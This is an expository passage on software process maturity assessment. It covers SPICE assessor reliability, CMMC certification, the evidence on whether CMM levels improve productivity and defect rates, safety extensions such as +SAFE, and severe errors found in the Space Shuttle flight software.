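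An assessor using the standard gives each process a capability level from 0 to 5. Level 0 means people do not really carry out the process, and Level 1 means they do and it achieves its purpose. Each higher level has two *process attributes*. At Level 2, for instance, the assessor checks whether people plan and monitor the work and whether they control the documents and code it produces.

The assessor rates how far the organization achieves each attribute. Up to 15 per cent counts as not achieved, above 15 and up to 50 as partially achieved, above 50 and up to 85 as largely achieved, and above 85 as fully achieved. A process reaches a level when the attributes of that level are at least largely achieved and those of every lower level are fully achieved.

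Suppose a company's peer reviews score 95 per cent on the Level 1 attribute, 84 per cent on both Level 2 attributes and 90 per cent on both Level 3 attributes. The process is at Level 2, because 84 per cent counts only as "largely" achieved. If an assessor gave the Level 2 attributes 86 per cent, the process would be at Level 3. The percentages express an assessor's judgment of the evidence rather than a measurement, and few people could reliably tell 84 per cent from 86.

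### Do assessors agree?

The SPICE trials tested how well assessors could make such distinctions, using an early draft that described the four grades in words. In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, El Emam, Briand and Smith studied one assessment at a British aircraft manufacturer with 5,000 employees. One internal and one external assessor sat through the same interviews and rated each of 15 processes separately. The researchers required a kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, reliably above 0.4. The ratings met this threshold for nine processes, with perfect agreement on four of them, and fell short for the other six.

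One of the six failures came from the way kappa is calculated. For software integration and testing, the two assessors matched on 94 per cent of their ratings, but nearly all the ratings were the same grade. If each assessor awarded "fully" 97 times out of 100 and "largely" three times, but they never gave "largely" to the same item, they would agree 94 per cent of the time. The agreement expected by chance would be 0.97² + 0.03², also about 94 per cent, so kappa would be roughly zero. Kappa can therefore be low even when assessors agree on most ratings, if nearly all the ratings are the same grade.

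Other failures showed a consistent difference between insiders and outsiders. The company's chief systems designer rated maintenance much lower than the outsider did. Insiders rated quality assurance and process definition higher than the outsider did. The insider who rated quality assurance thought his rating was more accurate because he knew things the interviewees had not mentioned. He may have been right, but a buyer could not have checked. For the remaining two processes, coding and peer reviews, the researchers found no systematic bias and suspected unclear definitions or too little evidence.

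Agreement on five processes improved substantially when the researchers merged the four grades into two, combining "fully" with "largely" and "partially" with "not". So assessors often agreed on whether a practice was broadly in place but disagreed about how completely. The rules for capability levels depend on this finer distinction, because a process cannot reach a higher level until the attributes of the lower levels are "fully" achieved.

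El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, pooled this study with three others. The 70 usable process ratings came from 19 projects in seven European organizations, and the median kappa was 0.62. He left out one case because an assessor was extremely biased, but a bidder could not count on such an exclusion in a real evaluation. Teams, however, would probably agree more often than the individual assessors he compared. He classed a kappa as excellent if it fell in the top quarter of the trials, and he did not examine how much agreement a contract decision needs.

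El Emam and Goldenson (1995), in *SPICE*, explain why that matters to a bidder. They treat an observed score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average that many repeated assessments would give. The reliability, r, is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between organizations. If s is the standard deviation of the observed scores, the usual size of the error is:

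standard error = s × √(1 − r)

Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that two bidders score 70 and 74. El Emam and Goldenson wanted a reliability of at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9. Even at 0.9, each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the difference between the two scores has one of about 4.5. The second bidder leads by only 4 points, so repeating both assessments could easily reverse the order. An error of this size might lead a company that wants to improve to work on its second most urgent problem first, but it would leave the losing bidder without a contract.

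The trials were meant to test a draft standard, and El Emam and colleagues mention no contract that depended on the ratings. The trials are therefore weak evidence about how assessors and staff behave when a contract depends on the ratings.

### The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

The US Defense Department has since made a cybersecurity rating a condition of contracts. Many of its contractors keep sensitive government information on their own networks. A contract clause had long required them to protect it, but the department mostly relied on their statements that they did. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, is meant to check those statements.

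The first version of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), published in 2020, had five levels and graded the maturity of a contractor's processes as well as its security measures. A revision announced in 2021 cut the levels to three and dropped the separate maturity requirements. The remaining security requirements increase with the sensitivity of the information a contractor handles, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) gives the number at each level.

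| Level | Security requirements | Assessor under the full plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic requirements | The contractor |
| 2 | 110, from a standard of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | The contractor or, in most cases, an authorized outside organization |
| 3 | The same 110, plus 24 from a second NIST standard | The Defense Department |

The main change at Level 2 is outside assessment. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the department expects about 37 per cent of the companies in its supply base to need that level, with about 35 per cent needing an outside certificate and 2 per cent able to assess themselves. The requirement also applies to subcontractors that handle the same kind of information. An outside assessor has less reason than the contractor to overlook a gap, although the contractor still chooses and pays the assessor.

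CMMC scoring combines a percentage with something close to the minimum rule. A contractor at Level 2 starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. With at least 88 points it can receive a conditional status if all the gaps are one-point items, with a narrow exception for encryption. This resembles the 1987 questionnaire, which required yes answers to 80 per cent of the questions and to a higher share of the important ones. Unlike the questionnaire, CMMC requires the contractor to close the remaining gaps, within a limit of 180 days set by the Department of Defense's chief information officer. The final status lasts three years but lapses if the company fails to affirm its compliance each year.

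The department planned to introduce the programme in annual phases. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025, when contracting officers began asking for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Outside certification at Level 2 was due to become a regular requirement on 10 November 2026, and Level 3 assessments a year later. But the department has paused the programme in Phase 1. SecurityMetrics, a company that sells compliance services, described Phase 2 as on hold as of July 2026, and the chief information officer's website also listed it as on hold in August. Unless the department lifts the pause, most contractors at Level 2 will continue to assess themselves after November. They still have to protect the information, because the underlying contract clause remains in force.

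## 1994–2007: Did higher levels bring better software?

A buyer who insists on a Level 3 supplier assumes that Level 3 suppliers deliver better software than Level 1 suppliers. When the Defense Department began to rely on this assumption, almost nobody had published evidence for it. In 1993 the SEI surveyed people who ran improvement programmes inside software organizations, and they ranked data on the benefits as their most pressing need. Their managers had funded several years of work and wanted to know what it had achieved.

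### Thirteen volunteers

In *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994) sought such figures from 20 organizations that had adopted the CMM early. Seven dropped out, some because they could not release their data and some because their measurements had little to do with their CMM work. The remaining 13 included Motorola, Hewlett-Packard, Texas Instruments and an Air Force logistics centre in Oklahoma City.

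These organizations counted defects and lines of code in different ways, so Herbsleb and colleagues compared each one only with its own past. They expressed the change as a yearly rate, like compound interest:

yearly gain = (final value / starting value)^(1/years) − 1

If productivity triples in three years, the gain is 3^(1/3) − 1, or 44 per cent a year.

| Measure | Organizations | Range | Median |
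|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in productivity | 4 | 9% to 67% | 35% |
| Yearly gain in early detection of defects | 3 | 6% to 25% | 22% |
| Yearly cut in development time | 2 | 15% to 23% | 19% |
| Yearly cut in defects reported after release | 5 | 10% to 94% | 39% |
| Savings for each dollar spent | 5 | $4.00 to $8.80 | $5.00 |

The second column shows how little data these impressive-looking medians are based on. Only four of the 13 organizations supplied a productivity figure, and only two supplied one for development time. An organization can also improve one measure at the expense of another, for instance by writing more code per day and testing it less. Herbsleb and colleagues could not rule this out, because few organizations sent a full set of measurements.

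The largest productivity gain, 67 per cent a year, came mainly from comparing two projects that built similar applications with some of the same staff. Only one project had adopted the improvements, which makes this the closest thing to an experiment in the collection. Herbsleb and colleagues thought the main reason for the difference was probably better handling of requirements, which the CMM places at Level 2. But if the improved project came later, some of its staff had already built a similar application, which could also have raised productivity. The next largest gain, 58 per cent, came from an organization that had started to reuse old code; without the reused code, the gain was 28 per cent. Reuse is not one of the CMM's key process areas, although Herbsleb and colleagues argue that this organization could not have managed it without a better process.

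The savings per dollar are harder to interpret. The organizations generally left out the hours that ordinary staff spent putting new procedures into practice, which makes the ratio look better, and the value of getting a product to market sooner, which makes it look worse. Some savings estimates also depended heavily on assumptions. The computer company Bull HN estimated that its Phoenix site saved at least $1.2 million a year by inspecting requirements and design documents. The estimate assumed that inspections remove half the defects present at each stage, and that a defect costs twice as much to remove if it survives to the next stage.

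Phoenix also had some more direct evidence. After the site began inspecting its bug fixes, the number of faulty fixes fell by half, although only about 13 per cent of the inspections found anything wrong. Herbsleb and colleagues suggest that the maintainers may have worked more carefully because they knew a colleague would check their fixes.

All 13 organizations had had good experiences with the CMM, and their figures came from divisions and projects that had succeeded. A sample chosen this way can show gains even if improvement programmes have no effect. If productivity rose in half of all organizations and fell in the other half for unrelated reasons, and only the first half sent in their figures, every published result would be a gain. Herbsleb and colleagues recognized the problem and offered their results as signs of what is possible in a supportive environment, which is about as much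 as such a sample can show.

The published case studies that El Emam and Briand (1997) reviewed were also all success stories. One of their examples was Raytheon, a defence contractor that rose from Level 1 to Level 3 in five years and cut rework from 41 to 11 per cent of project costs. A change that large is unlikely to be noise, but it doesn't show what happened at companies that tried the same thing and gave up. The SEI (2004) later gathered results from 23 organizations that used CMMI, through conference presentations and direct contact, but these were volunteers too, so adding them did not remove the bias.

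### What the staff said

In *After the Appraisal* (1995), Goldenson and Herbsleb also tried to reach organizations that were struggling. They looked for people who had seen what followed 61 appraisals held in the United States and Canada in 1992 and 1993, seeking a project manager, a senior developer and the head of the improvement group for each. Of the 167 people they contacted, 138 replied, covering 56 of the appraisals.

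Respondents at higher levels reported better performance. At Level 1, 39 per cent rated their organization's ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 80 per cent at Level 3. Almost two-thirds of Level 3 respondents called their products excellent, compared with 8 per cent at Level 1. Productivity and morale also rose with maturity. Customer satisfaction dipped at Level 2, which Goldenson and Herbsleb could not explain. The link between maturity and meeting budgets fell just short of statistical significance.

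The same person reported both the organization's current level and its performance, so even a good response rate does not remove the risk of bias. Someone who has worked for years to reach Level 3 may judge the product generously. Goldenson and Herbsleb were reassured to find almost no systematic difference between the answers of managers, developers and improvement staff. This suggests that enthusiasts were not driving the results, but it does not rule out a bias shared by the whole organization. The higher schedule ratings may also reflect later promised dates, as with the hospital billing team.

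All the respondents at Level 3 worked for government contractors, so a comparison between Level 1 and Level 3 is partly a comparison between industries. When Goldenson and Herbsleb left the contractors out, the links between maturity level and schedule, budget and morale were statistically significant, and the other three were close to significance.

The respondents also reported problems that a success story would have left out. Almost half reported a lot of disillusionment over the lack of improvement, and about a quarter said that nothing much had changed. The work had taken longer than expected for 77 per cent and cost more than expected for 68 per cent. Yet nearly three-quarters thought the appraisal had been well worth the money, and 84 per cent disagreed that the process had become more rigid and bureaucratic.

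### Motorola's projects, level by level

Diaz and Sligo (1997), in *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, compared 34 projects by maturity level at Motorola's Government Electronics Division, which had about 350 engineers working on software.

| Level | Defects per million lines | Productivity, relative to Level 2 | Speed, relative to an older project | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
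| 1 | not available | not available | 1.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 890 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 411 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 205 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 126 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 9 |

Defects fall by a factor of seven from Level 2 to Level 5, roughly halving at each step. Code size is measured in "assembly-equivalent" lines, which let engineers compare programs written in different languages. In Diaz and Sligo's example, five such lines correspond to one line of source code, so defects fall from about 4.5 to 0.6 per thousand lines of source code.

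These figures come from different projects at about the same time, though people often cite them as if they described one organization climbing the levels. Each project assessed itself every quarter by scoring each activity from 1 to 10, and it reached a level when its average score in every key process area was at least 7. Outside assessors had placed the whole division at Level 4 in November 1995, yet half of the 34 projects rated themselves lower, 12 of them at Level 1 or 2. The teams may have been harsher than the assessors. If they were not, a buyer who hired a Level 4 division could easily have received a Level 2 project.

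Motorola also counted a problem as a defect only if it escaped into a later phase than the one where it arose. A problem caught in the same phase was an "error" and stayed out of the total. A project that starts to review its designs therefore records fewer defects even if its designers make as many mistakes as before. Catching mistakes early saves money, but the figures do not show how many reached the customer.

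Most of the projects were still under way, so Diaz and Sligo divided the defects by the share of the code that counted as finished. This may have favoured the higher levels, because the division was trying to start all its new projects at Level 5. The Level 5 projects were therefore probably younger on average, with much of their testing still to come.

Speed and productivity both fell at Level 3. Diaz and Sligo blame the number of new practices staff have to absorb at Level 3, and conclude that it is the least beneficial level to aim for. That would be a problem for a buyer who asks for Level 3, but there were five projects at that level, so a single bad one could have caused the drop.

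Motorola was also pursuing its Six Sigma quality programme and a separate campaign to make its development cycles ten times faster. Diaz and Sligo acknowledge that the CMM does not deserve all the credit, but their calculation of a 677 per cent return attributes the whole saving to it. They assume that every defect costs $1,600 to fix, so that a typical project spends $712,000 on rework at Level 2 and $100,800 at Level 5. They then divide the difference by $90,180, the project's share of current spending on improvement. They leave out the cost of the years of earlier work that brought the division to that point.

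### Thirty products from one firm

Several researchers used regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor while others stay fixed. Krishnan and Kellner (1999), in *Measuring process consistency*, measured how consistently 45 projects at a large software vendor met the CMM's goals. Projects that met them more consistently had fewer defects. According to Agrawal and Chari (2007), in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, staff capability also predicted defects in Krishnan and Kellner's study, and both results were significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. The CMM leaves out staff capability, so the study gives some support both to the model and to critics such as Bach, who thought good people mattered more than process.

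The most informative of these studies follows one division from 1984 to 1996. In that time the division wrote 3.5 million lines of code for a system that manufacturers use to plan their materials, and it worked hard throughout to improve its processes. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998) reported early results for 30 of the division's products. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) gave the fuller analysis.

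Their question was whether better quality has to cost more, and they split it into two steps. The first equation predicts a product's quality from the maturity of the process, allowing for the size and complexity of the product:

ln(quality) = a + b × ln(maturity) + c × ln(size) + d × ln(complexity)

Because of the logarithms, b is a ratio of percentage changes. Agrawal and Chari report that a 1 per cent increase in maturity was associated with an increase of about 1.59 per cent in quality.

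The second step predicts effort from quality and maturity together, allowing for size and for how ambiguous the customer's requirements were. A similar equation predicts development time. Maturity can therefore affect effort in two ways. At a given level of quality, higher maturity went with more effort, as one would expect if reviews, plans and records take time. Higher maturity also went with higher quality, and Harter and colleagues found in 1998 that 1 per cent more quality went with 0.61 per cent less effort and 0.45 per cent less development time.

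The indirect effect is 1.59 × 0.61, or about 0.97, so 1 per cent more maturity saves roughly 0.97 per cent of effort through better quality. Total effort falls if the work that maturity adds is less than that. Harter and colleagues found that it was, and that development time fell as well. This estimate is approximate because it combines numbers from different versions of the study, but it shows that the argument depends on the size of the savings from quality. If they had been half as large, the added effort could have outweighed them.

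Paulk and colleagues had argued that maturity saves money by removing rework. This is better evidence for that theory than a simple correlation between maturity and cost would be, because the two routes separate the cost of the extra practices from the savings that follow. Harter and colleagues also examined nine supporting activities, such as quality assurance and project management, and found that higher quality went with lower costs in seven of them. Management costs fell considerably as quality rose because problems drew in senior managers, whose time is expensive. Each improvement raised quality by less than the one before, so much of the benefit may have come early.

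A one per cent increase in maturity is hard to interpret, however, because maturity levels are ordinal and a logarithm treats them as amounts. If the equation uses the level numbers, going from Level 1 to Level 2 doubles maturity, while going from Level 4 to Level 5 raises it by only a quarter. With a coefficient of 1.59, quality would triple in the first case and rise by 43 per cent in the second. Numbering the levels differently would change both figures. Harter and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with a method that uses only rank order and got similar results, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

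A more serious problem is that the staff learned the application and tools improved over the same 12 years in which the division's processes matured. The equations Harter and colleagues published have no term for the year or the staff's experience, so the coefficient on maturity may include some of the effect of both. The division also built one large system, which makes the products easier to compare but provides little evidence about other firms.

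Harter and Slaughter (2000), in *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, used 12 years of records from such a division to ask whether the benefit lasted until customers were using the software. They measured quality during development, during the customer's acceptance tests and in production. Products that were good at one stage tended to be good at the next, so early quality carried through. Maturity also had a direct effect at each stage, but the evidence for it weakened over the three stages and was least certain in production, which matters most to customers. The estimated effect was 4.1 times its standard error in development, 2.1 times in acceptance and 1.6 times in production, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2.

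### Thirty-seven projects at Level 5

The lower levels had some support by 2000, but there was little evidence about the top. Agrawal and Chari obtained data on 37 projects from four large outsourcing companies, all at Level 5. Most of the projects built business applications. For each one they recorded the size of the program, its complexity, the skill of the staff, how often the requirements changed, how far managers had shortened the schedule and several other factors that earlier researchers had linked to results. Only size predicted effort, development time or defects. Their equation for effort is:

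effort in person-days = 89 × (thousands of lines of code)^0.61

Agrawal and Chari's equations predict about 1,480 person-days of effort for a program of 100,000 lines, and 53 per cent more for one twice as long. Agrawal and Chari tested the equations on projects they had left out of the fitting. They report an average error of about 12 per cent for effort and development time, and about 49 per cent for defects that customers found in the first three months.

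"Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time: A Study of CMM Level 5 Projects" (2007) concludes that a very mature process protects projects from the usual sources of trouble, such as weak staff or shifting requirements, and so makes results more uniform. This is what the CMM's theory predicts. But every project in the sample was at Level 5. Without lower-level projects for comparison, nobody can tell whether maturity produced the uniformity or whether large outsourcing companies that write business software get uniform results anyway.

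The other factors may also have shown no effect simply because they varied so little. In 21 of the 37 projects, managers had not shortened the team's schedule. Requirements changed only seven times per project, on average, after the customer and the company had agreed on them. The companies' staff said that they helped clients write clearer requirements, which may itself be a benefit of maturity, but a study of projects with few changes cannot show that a Level 5 company copes well with many. Only 28 projects had a complete set of measurements, which also makes small effects easy to miss.

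The error of 12 per cent is hard to reconcile with the other numbers in the paper. Size explained a little over 65 per cent of the variation in effort on a logarithmic scale. Sizes varied enormously, with an average of about 360,000 lines, while the equation implies that the typical project had about 86,000. If sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which Agrawal and Chari found roughly true, the unexplained third of the variation implies that predictions were commonly wrong by a factor of about two. Comparing the logarithms of effort instead of the person-days does give errors of around 10 per cent, so the reported figure may have been calculated that way. This is only an inference, because Agrawal and Chari define the error in terms of actual effort. If it is correct, it undoes their favourable comparison with earlier estimating methods, whose errors ranged from 36 per cent to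 several hundred.

The defect result is disappointing even without such a correction. Level 4 is supposed to bring quality under quantitative control, yet these companies were at level 5 and their defects were still much harder to predict than their costs.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Nearly all these studies found similar results, but they share several flaws. El Emam and Briand concluded that none of the work they reviewed had shown that better processes caused the benefits. Organizations that improve their processes usually also buy tools, replace staff and gain experience, and some would have improved anyway. Success may even lead to better processes, because a company with steady contracts and satisfied customers can more easily spare people to write procedures.

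Companies often start improvement programmes after a run of bad projects, and the projects that follow an unusually bad run tend to be better whatever the company does. This can make a programme look more effective than it is. One of the most dramatic results that Herbsleb and colleagues collected came from an organization that began with an unusually high rate of defects.

Air Force data avoided at least one of these problems. The Air Force collected cost and schedule figures on its contracts whatever the contractor's maturity, so immature companies could not drop out for lack of records. Two Air Force captains, Flowe and Thordahl (1994), compared ratings with performance on defence contracts in *A Correlational Study of the SEI's Capability Maturity Model*. El Emam and Briand summarize a study of this kind on past Air Force contracts, in which projects at higher levels generally came closer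 to their planned cost and schedule. The study measured results against the plan, so it is evidence that mature contractors plan more accurately, but it does not show that they work more cheaply.

The missing records of immature organizations can also make the CMM look less effective. At Motorola, the three Level 1 projects had no defect figure. When such projects drop out of a study, the remaining ones are more alike, and El Emam and Briand note that this makes the link between maturity and results look weaker.

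A composite score can also hide which practices are linked to better results. El Emam and Briand describe a study that rated information systems departments on standardization, project management, tools and organization, and compared the ratings with how well the departments handled users' requirements. The total score had a statistically significant correlation of 0.33 with the quality of service, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But when the researchers tested the four ratings separately, only organization was related to service, with a correlation of 0.58. A department that raised its total score by buying tools would have had little reason to expect better service. Most CMM studies use the overall level, so they cannot show whether a single practice, such as peer review, accounts for most of the gain.

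### How much a level is worth

*Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort* (Clark, 2000) gives the most useful single estimate because Clark tried to separate the effect of maturity from the effects of other changes that organizations make at the same time. In his sample of 161 projects, a rise of one level cut development effort by 4 to 11 per cent. If the same percentage applied at every step, a rise from Level 1 to Level 5 would cut effort by 15 to 37 per cent.

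Clark's estimated gain is far smaller than the early collections suggested. El Emam and Briand cite a median of 25 months to move from Level 1 to Level 2, and the same from Level 2 to Level 3. At that pace, Clark's estimate implies that productivity rises by roughly 2 to 6 per cent a year, compared with the median of 35 per cent among the volunteers. The two figures measure different things, because the volunteers were also reusing code and changing their tools. But the difference is a fair indication of how much selection and simultaneous changes can add to reported gains.

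A small effect may still be worthwhile. Motorola spent about 1.5 per cent of its software staff's time on improvement. If other organizations spend about the same, moving up one level over two years would take 3 per cent of a year's effort, and even the low end of Clark's range would recover that in the first year after the move. However, Agrawal and Chari mention a study in which process improvement had no significant relationship with development cost.

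Based on these studies, an organization that reaches the middle levels by getting its projects under control and starting to review its work will probably have fewer defects in development and spend somewhat less on rework. The evidence that Level 5 is better than Level 3 comes largely from Motorola's self-assessed projects, because the Level 5 sample had no comparison group.

The records that Harter and his colleagues used show that one division did better as it matured. They don't show whether a Level 3 company will do better than a different company at Level 2, which is what a buyer wants to know. The survey and the Air Force contracts bear on that question, but their evidence is about opinions and keeping to a plan. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) still called the earlier findings on defects "equivocal", and most of those findings came from counting all defects equally, whether a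 misspelled menu or a failed alarm.

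## 2007–2012: Severe defects and safety-critical software

An organization whose reviews mostly catch cosmetic mistakes could climb the levels, halve its defects and still have as many crashes as before.

### 7,545 defects in one system

In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter looked for this pattern in the records of one system. Over about twenty years, one division of a large information technology company wrote 7.7 million lines of code to manage a customer's inventory. Appraisers from outside the division rated it at Level 1 early on and Level 5 by the end. The developer and the customer found 6,190 defects before the customer accepted the software, and users found another 1,355 in production.

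Each defect had one of four severity grades. A critical defect crashed the system, a serious one made a function fail, and the other two grades were minor and cosmetic. Harter and colleagues combined the top two grades into "high severity". The contract required the developer to fix high-severity production defects quickly but let the others wait for a later release, which gave the developer a motive to grade leniently. The developer, customer and users all reviewed the production grades against the standards in the contract, a better safeguard than most earlier studies had.

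The model takes each defect that somebody found and estimates the probability that it was severe. It uses a probit equation:

probability of high severity = Φ(a + b × maturity + c × size + d × complexity + e × ambiguity + interactions)

Φ uses the bell curve to convert the score in brackets, which can take any value, to a probability. A score of 0 gives 50 per cent and a score of 1 gives 84 per cent. Ambiguity is a rating from 1 to 5 of how unclear the customer's requirements were. The interaction terms let the effect of maturity vary between projects. For production defects, the equation also includes the share of the project's earlier defects that were severe.

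An average project at Level 1 has a score of about 0.84 for production defects, which means that 80 per cent of them are severe. Each further level lowers the score by 0.37, so at Level 5 it is −0.64 and 26 per cent are severe. For defects found before acceptance, each further level lowers the score by only 0.07. The table gives the predicted share of severe defects for different kinds of project, where "simple" and "complex" mean half a standard deviation below and above the average.

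| Project | Before acceptance, Level 1 | Before acceptance, Level 5 | In production, Level 1 | In production, Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% | 53% | 80% | 26% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% | 77% | 37% |
| Complex | 66% | 45% | 83% | 17% |
| Small | 58% | 61% | 79% | 33% |
| Large | 69% | 44% | 81% | 20% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% | 78% | 24% |
| Ambiguous requirements | 63% | 59% | 82% | 29% |

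Before acceptance, maturity made almost no difference to simple or small projects but a considerable difference to complex or large ones. Harter and colleagues think that disciplined management mainly solves coordination problems, which small projects have fewer of.

Before acceptance, maturity reduced severe defects much less when the requirements were ambiguous. For production defects, the interaction between maturity and ambiguity was not statistically significant. Harter and colleagues had expected maturity to reduce severe defects because Capers Jones, an authority on software measurement, had found that the worst defects usually start as mistakes in the requirements and the next worst as mistakes in the design. The CMM makes organizations review both, but reviewers can check a design against a requirement only if they know what the requirement means.

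### How much the severity result shows

The model predicts the share of defects that are severe, which can fall because people report more minor ones. Suppose users of an average Level 1 project find 100 defects, 80 of them severe. At Level 5 only 26 per cent are severe, so the number of severe defects must have fallen unless the total roughly tripled. Earlier studies found that totals fall with maturity, so the production result probably reflects a real decrease in severe defects.

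The same check is much less reassuring for defects found before acceptance. The severe share falls from 64 to 53 per cent, so a rise of about 20 per cent in total defects would keep the number of severe defects the same. A mature organization might well find 20 per cent more defects at this stage because it looks harder. The statistical evidence is also weaker. Harter and colleagues used a one-sided test, which covers an effect in only one direction, and the result would fall just outside the usual 5 per cent threshold in a two-sided test.

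The 7,545 defects also come from about 70 products, judging by the averages that Harter and colleagues report. All the defects in one product share nearly the same maturity score, so the study has fewer independent observations of maturity than defects. Harter and colleagues do not say whether their significance tests allowed for this.

They did answer one objection to the earlier work on a similar division, that staff learn over time. When they added team experience, turnover and team size to the model, none had a significant effect. The division also slipped from Level 3 to Level 2 in the thirteenth year and recovered in the next, which helps a little to separate the effect of maturity from that of time. The model still has no term for the calendar year, so better tools or a better-informed customer could account for some of the improvement.

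The definition of "severe" is the main limitation for anyone worried about disasters. It covered about 60 per cent of the defects, so these were everyday failures. Harter and colleagues compare their data with a sample of Jones's in which 3 per cent of defects were in the top category, crashes, and 47 per cent were in the second, failed functions. If the proportions were similar in their own data, the result is almost entirely about failed functions, and crashes could have followed a different trend without changing it much.

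### Hewlett-Packard's 10X programme

Hewlett-Packard's figures seem to show the opposite. Its "10X" programme aimed to cut both the density of defects found after release and the number of critical and serious defects tenfold in five years. After nine years, the density had fallen sixfold, but the number of critical and serious defects had fallen only 2.5-fold. Harter and colleagues take these figures from a 1997 book by Hewlett-Packard's Robert Grady and call them anecdotal.

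If both figures describe the same amount of code, less severe defects fell faster than severe ones. A product that began with 100 defects, 30 of them severe, would end with about 17, of which 12 were severe. But density is measured per line of code, whereas the goal for severe defects was about their number. If the company's code had grown by 10 per cent a year, it would have had about 2.4 times as much after nine years, and both figures could be true with no change in the share of defects that were severe. Harter and colleagues also do not say that the programme followed the CMM, so it is weak evidence about maturity levels. It does show why a manager who is told that defects fell sixfold should ask whether severe defects fell as much.

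### What +SAFE added to CMMI

The Australian defence department's purchasing arm, the Defence Materiel Organisation, used CMMI appraisals to judge the risk of hiring a supplier. The department worried about severe failures because some suppliers built products that could kill people. *Extending the Integrated Capability Maturity Model (CMMI) for Safety-related Applications* (Robinson, Lindsay and Pitman, 2000) proposed an addition to the model for such products. According to *Extending the CMMI for Safety and Security* (Ibrahim, Jarzombek and Ashford, 2002), the Australians developed the first version, called +SAFE, in December 2001 with support from the US Defense Department.

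The SEI published a later edition, the Defence Materiel Organisation's *+SAFE, V1.2* (2007), as a technical note. It explains that the parts of CMMI that an appraisal team has to check do not mention safety, which comes up only slightly in the explanatory material. An organization could therefore do well in an appraisal while its safety work was inadequate. More notes about safety in the existing process areas would not have given appraisers enough guidance to reach consistent judgments, so +SAFE adds two process areas.

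| Process area | Goals |
|---|---|
| Safety management | Develop safety plans; monitor safety incidents; manage safety-related suppliers |
| Safety engineering | Identify hazards, accidents and sources of hazards; analyse hazards and assess risks; define and maintain safety requirements; design for safety; support safety acceptance |

Suppose the hospital billing team wins a contract to write software for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. The ordinary CMMI practices cover planning the work, controlling changes and testing the software against its requirements. In safety engineering, the team starts with a possible accident, here an overdose, and identifies the hazards that could lead to it, such as a pump that runs too fast. It estimates how likely and how harmful each hazard is and compares that risk with the level the customer or regulator accepts. It then writes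 a requirement, perhaps that the pump must stop when the flow exceeds the prescribed rate. Without this analysis, the team could meet all its requirements and still deliver a pump that keeps running when the flow is too fast.

The Defence Materiel Organisation described safety techniques as "appropriate", meaning that experts agree they are suitable, rather than "effective", because there was little quantitative evidence that the recommended techniques achieved their targets. It also stated that a +SAFE appraisal does not assess whether a product is safe. Trained CMMI appraisers with no safety expertise were supposed to be able to use +SAFE, which made appraisals easier to arrange but more dependent on the written guidance.

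+SAFE extended only the continuous form of CMMI. A supplier's overall maturity level did not depend on it, so a buyer who looked only at that level learned nothing about safety. ISO/IEC (2011) added a safety extension to the rival family of standards, saying that the existing assessment models were not a sufficient basis for judging the development of complex safety-related systems. It withdrew the extension in February 2026. CMMI now has its own safety practices, described in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Safety*.

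### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The group that wrote the Space Shuttle's main flight software had to think about accidents from the start. It worked first for IBM and eventually for United Space Alliance, NASA's main contractor for Shuttle operations. United Space Alliance (2001) describes the group as the first project assessed at Level 5 and reports fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand modified lines of code. The Shuttle also carried a separate backup system that the crew could switch to if the main software failed.

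SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* reports that only three Shuttle software errors had appeared in flight in twelve years and that no software error had ever endangered a crew. But in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015), James Orr, who had worked on the software for decades, lists seven errors that flew on the Shuttle or sat on the launch pad and could have killed the crew. The two accounts are compatible only if "endangered" means that an error took effect during a mission, since none of the seven did.

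The crew of the second flight found one of them in September 1981, when the main computers all froze during a simulated emergency landing in Spain. The second and third engines had failed about a second apart, and the third engine's failure restarted a piece of code before it had finished its first run. The code then jumped to unrelated instructions, and the computers got stuck in a loop. The backup system took over successfully.

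The programmers then audited the software for other code that could be interrupted halfway, but they missed an error of this kind that could have left the Shuttle's control jets without fuel if a second engine failed within a particular 1.5-second window. Switching to the backup would not have helped. Orr reports that the audit should have found the error, but reviewers apparently dismissed the scenario because the requirements for emergency landings were confusing. The group found the error in March 1986, after it had been on board since the first flight. This is one case, but it fits the finding of Harter and colleagues that good processes help less when requirements are unclear.

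A severe error can also come from a trivial change. In 1982, programmers replaced a fixed acceleration limit of 0.05 g with one that NASA could adjust for each mission. Someone supplied the number in the wrong units, so the software used 1.61 g. The group had inspected the change but not tested it, and a crew found the mistake in the simulator before the software flew.

Five of the seven errors were found between the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and the next flight in September 1988. NASA and its contractors were searching for remaining risks during that time, although some of the errors turned up while engineers were preparing the software for new computers. Orr lists no error of this kind that flew and was found after flights resumed, even though the software still had more than 300 lesser errors when Challenger was lost. This is good evidence that a disciplined group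 can remove severe errors, but it is less clear how much the group's maturity contributed, because the new computers also allowed far more testing from 1991.

### One-fiftieth of the risk

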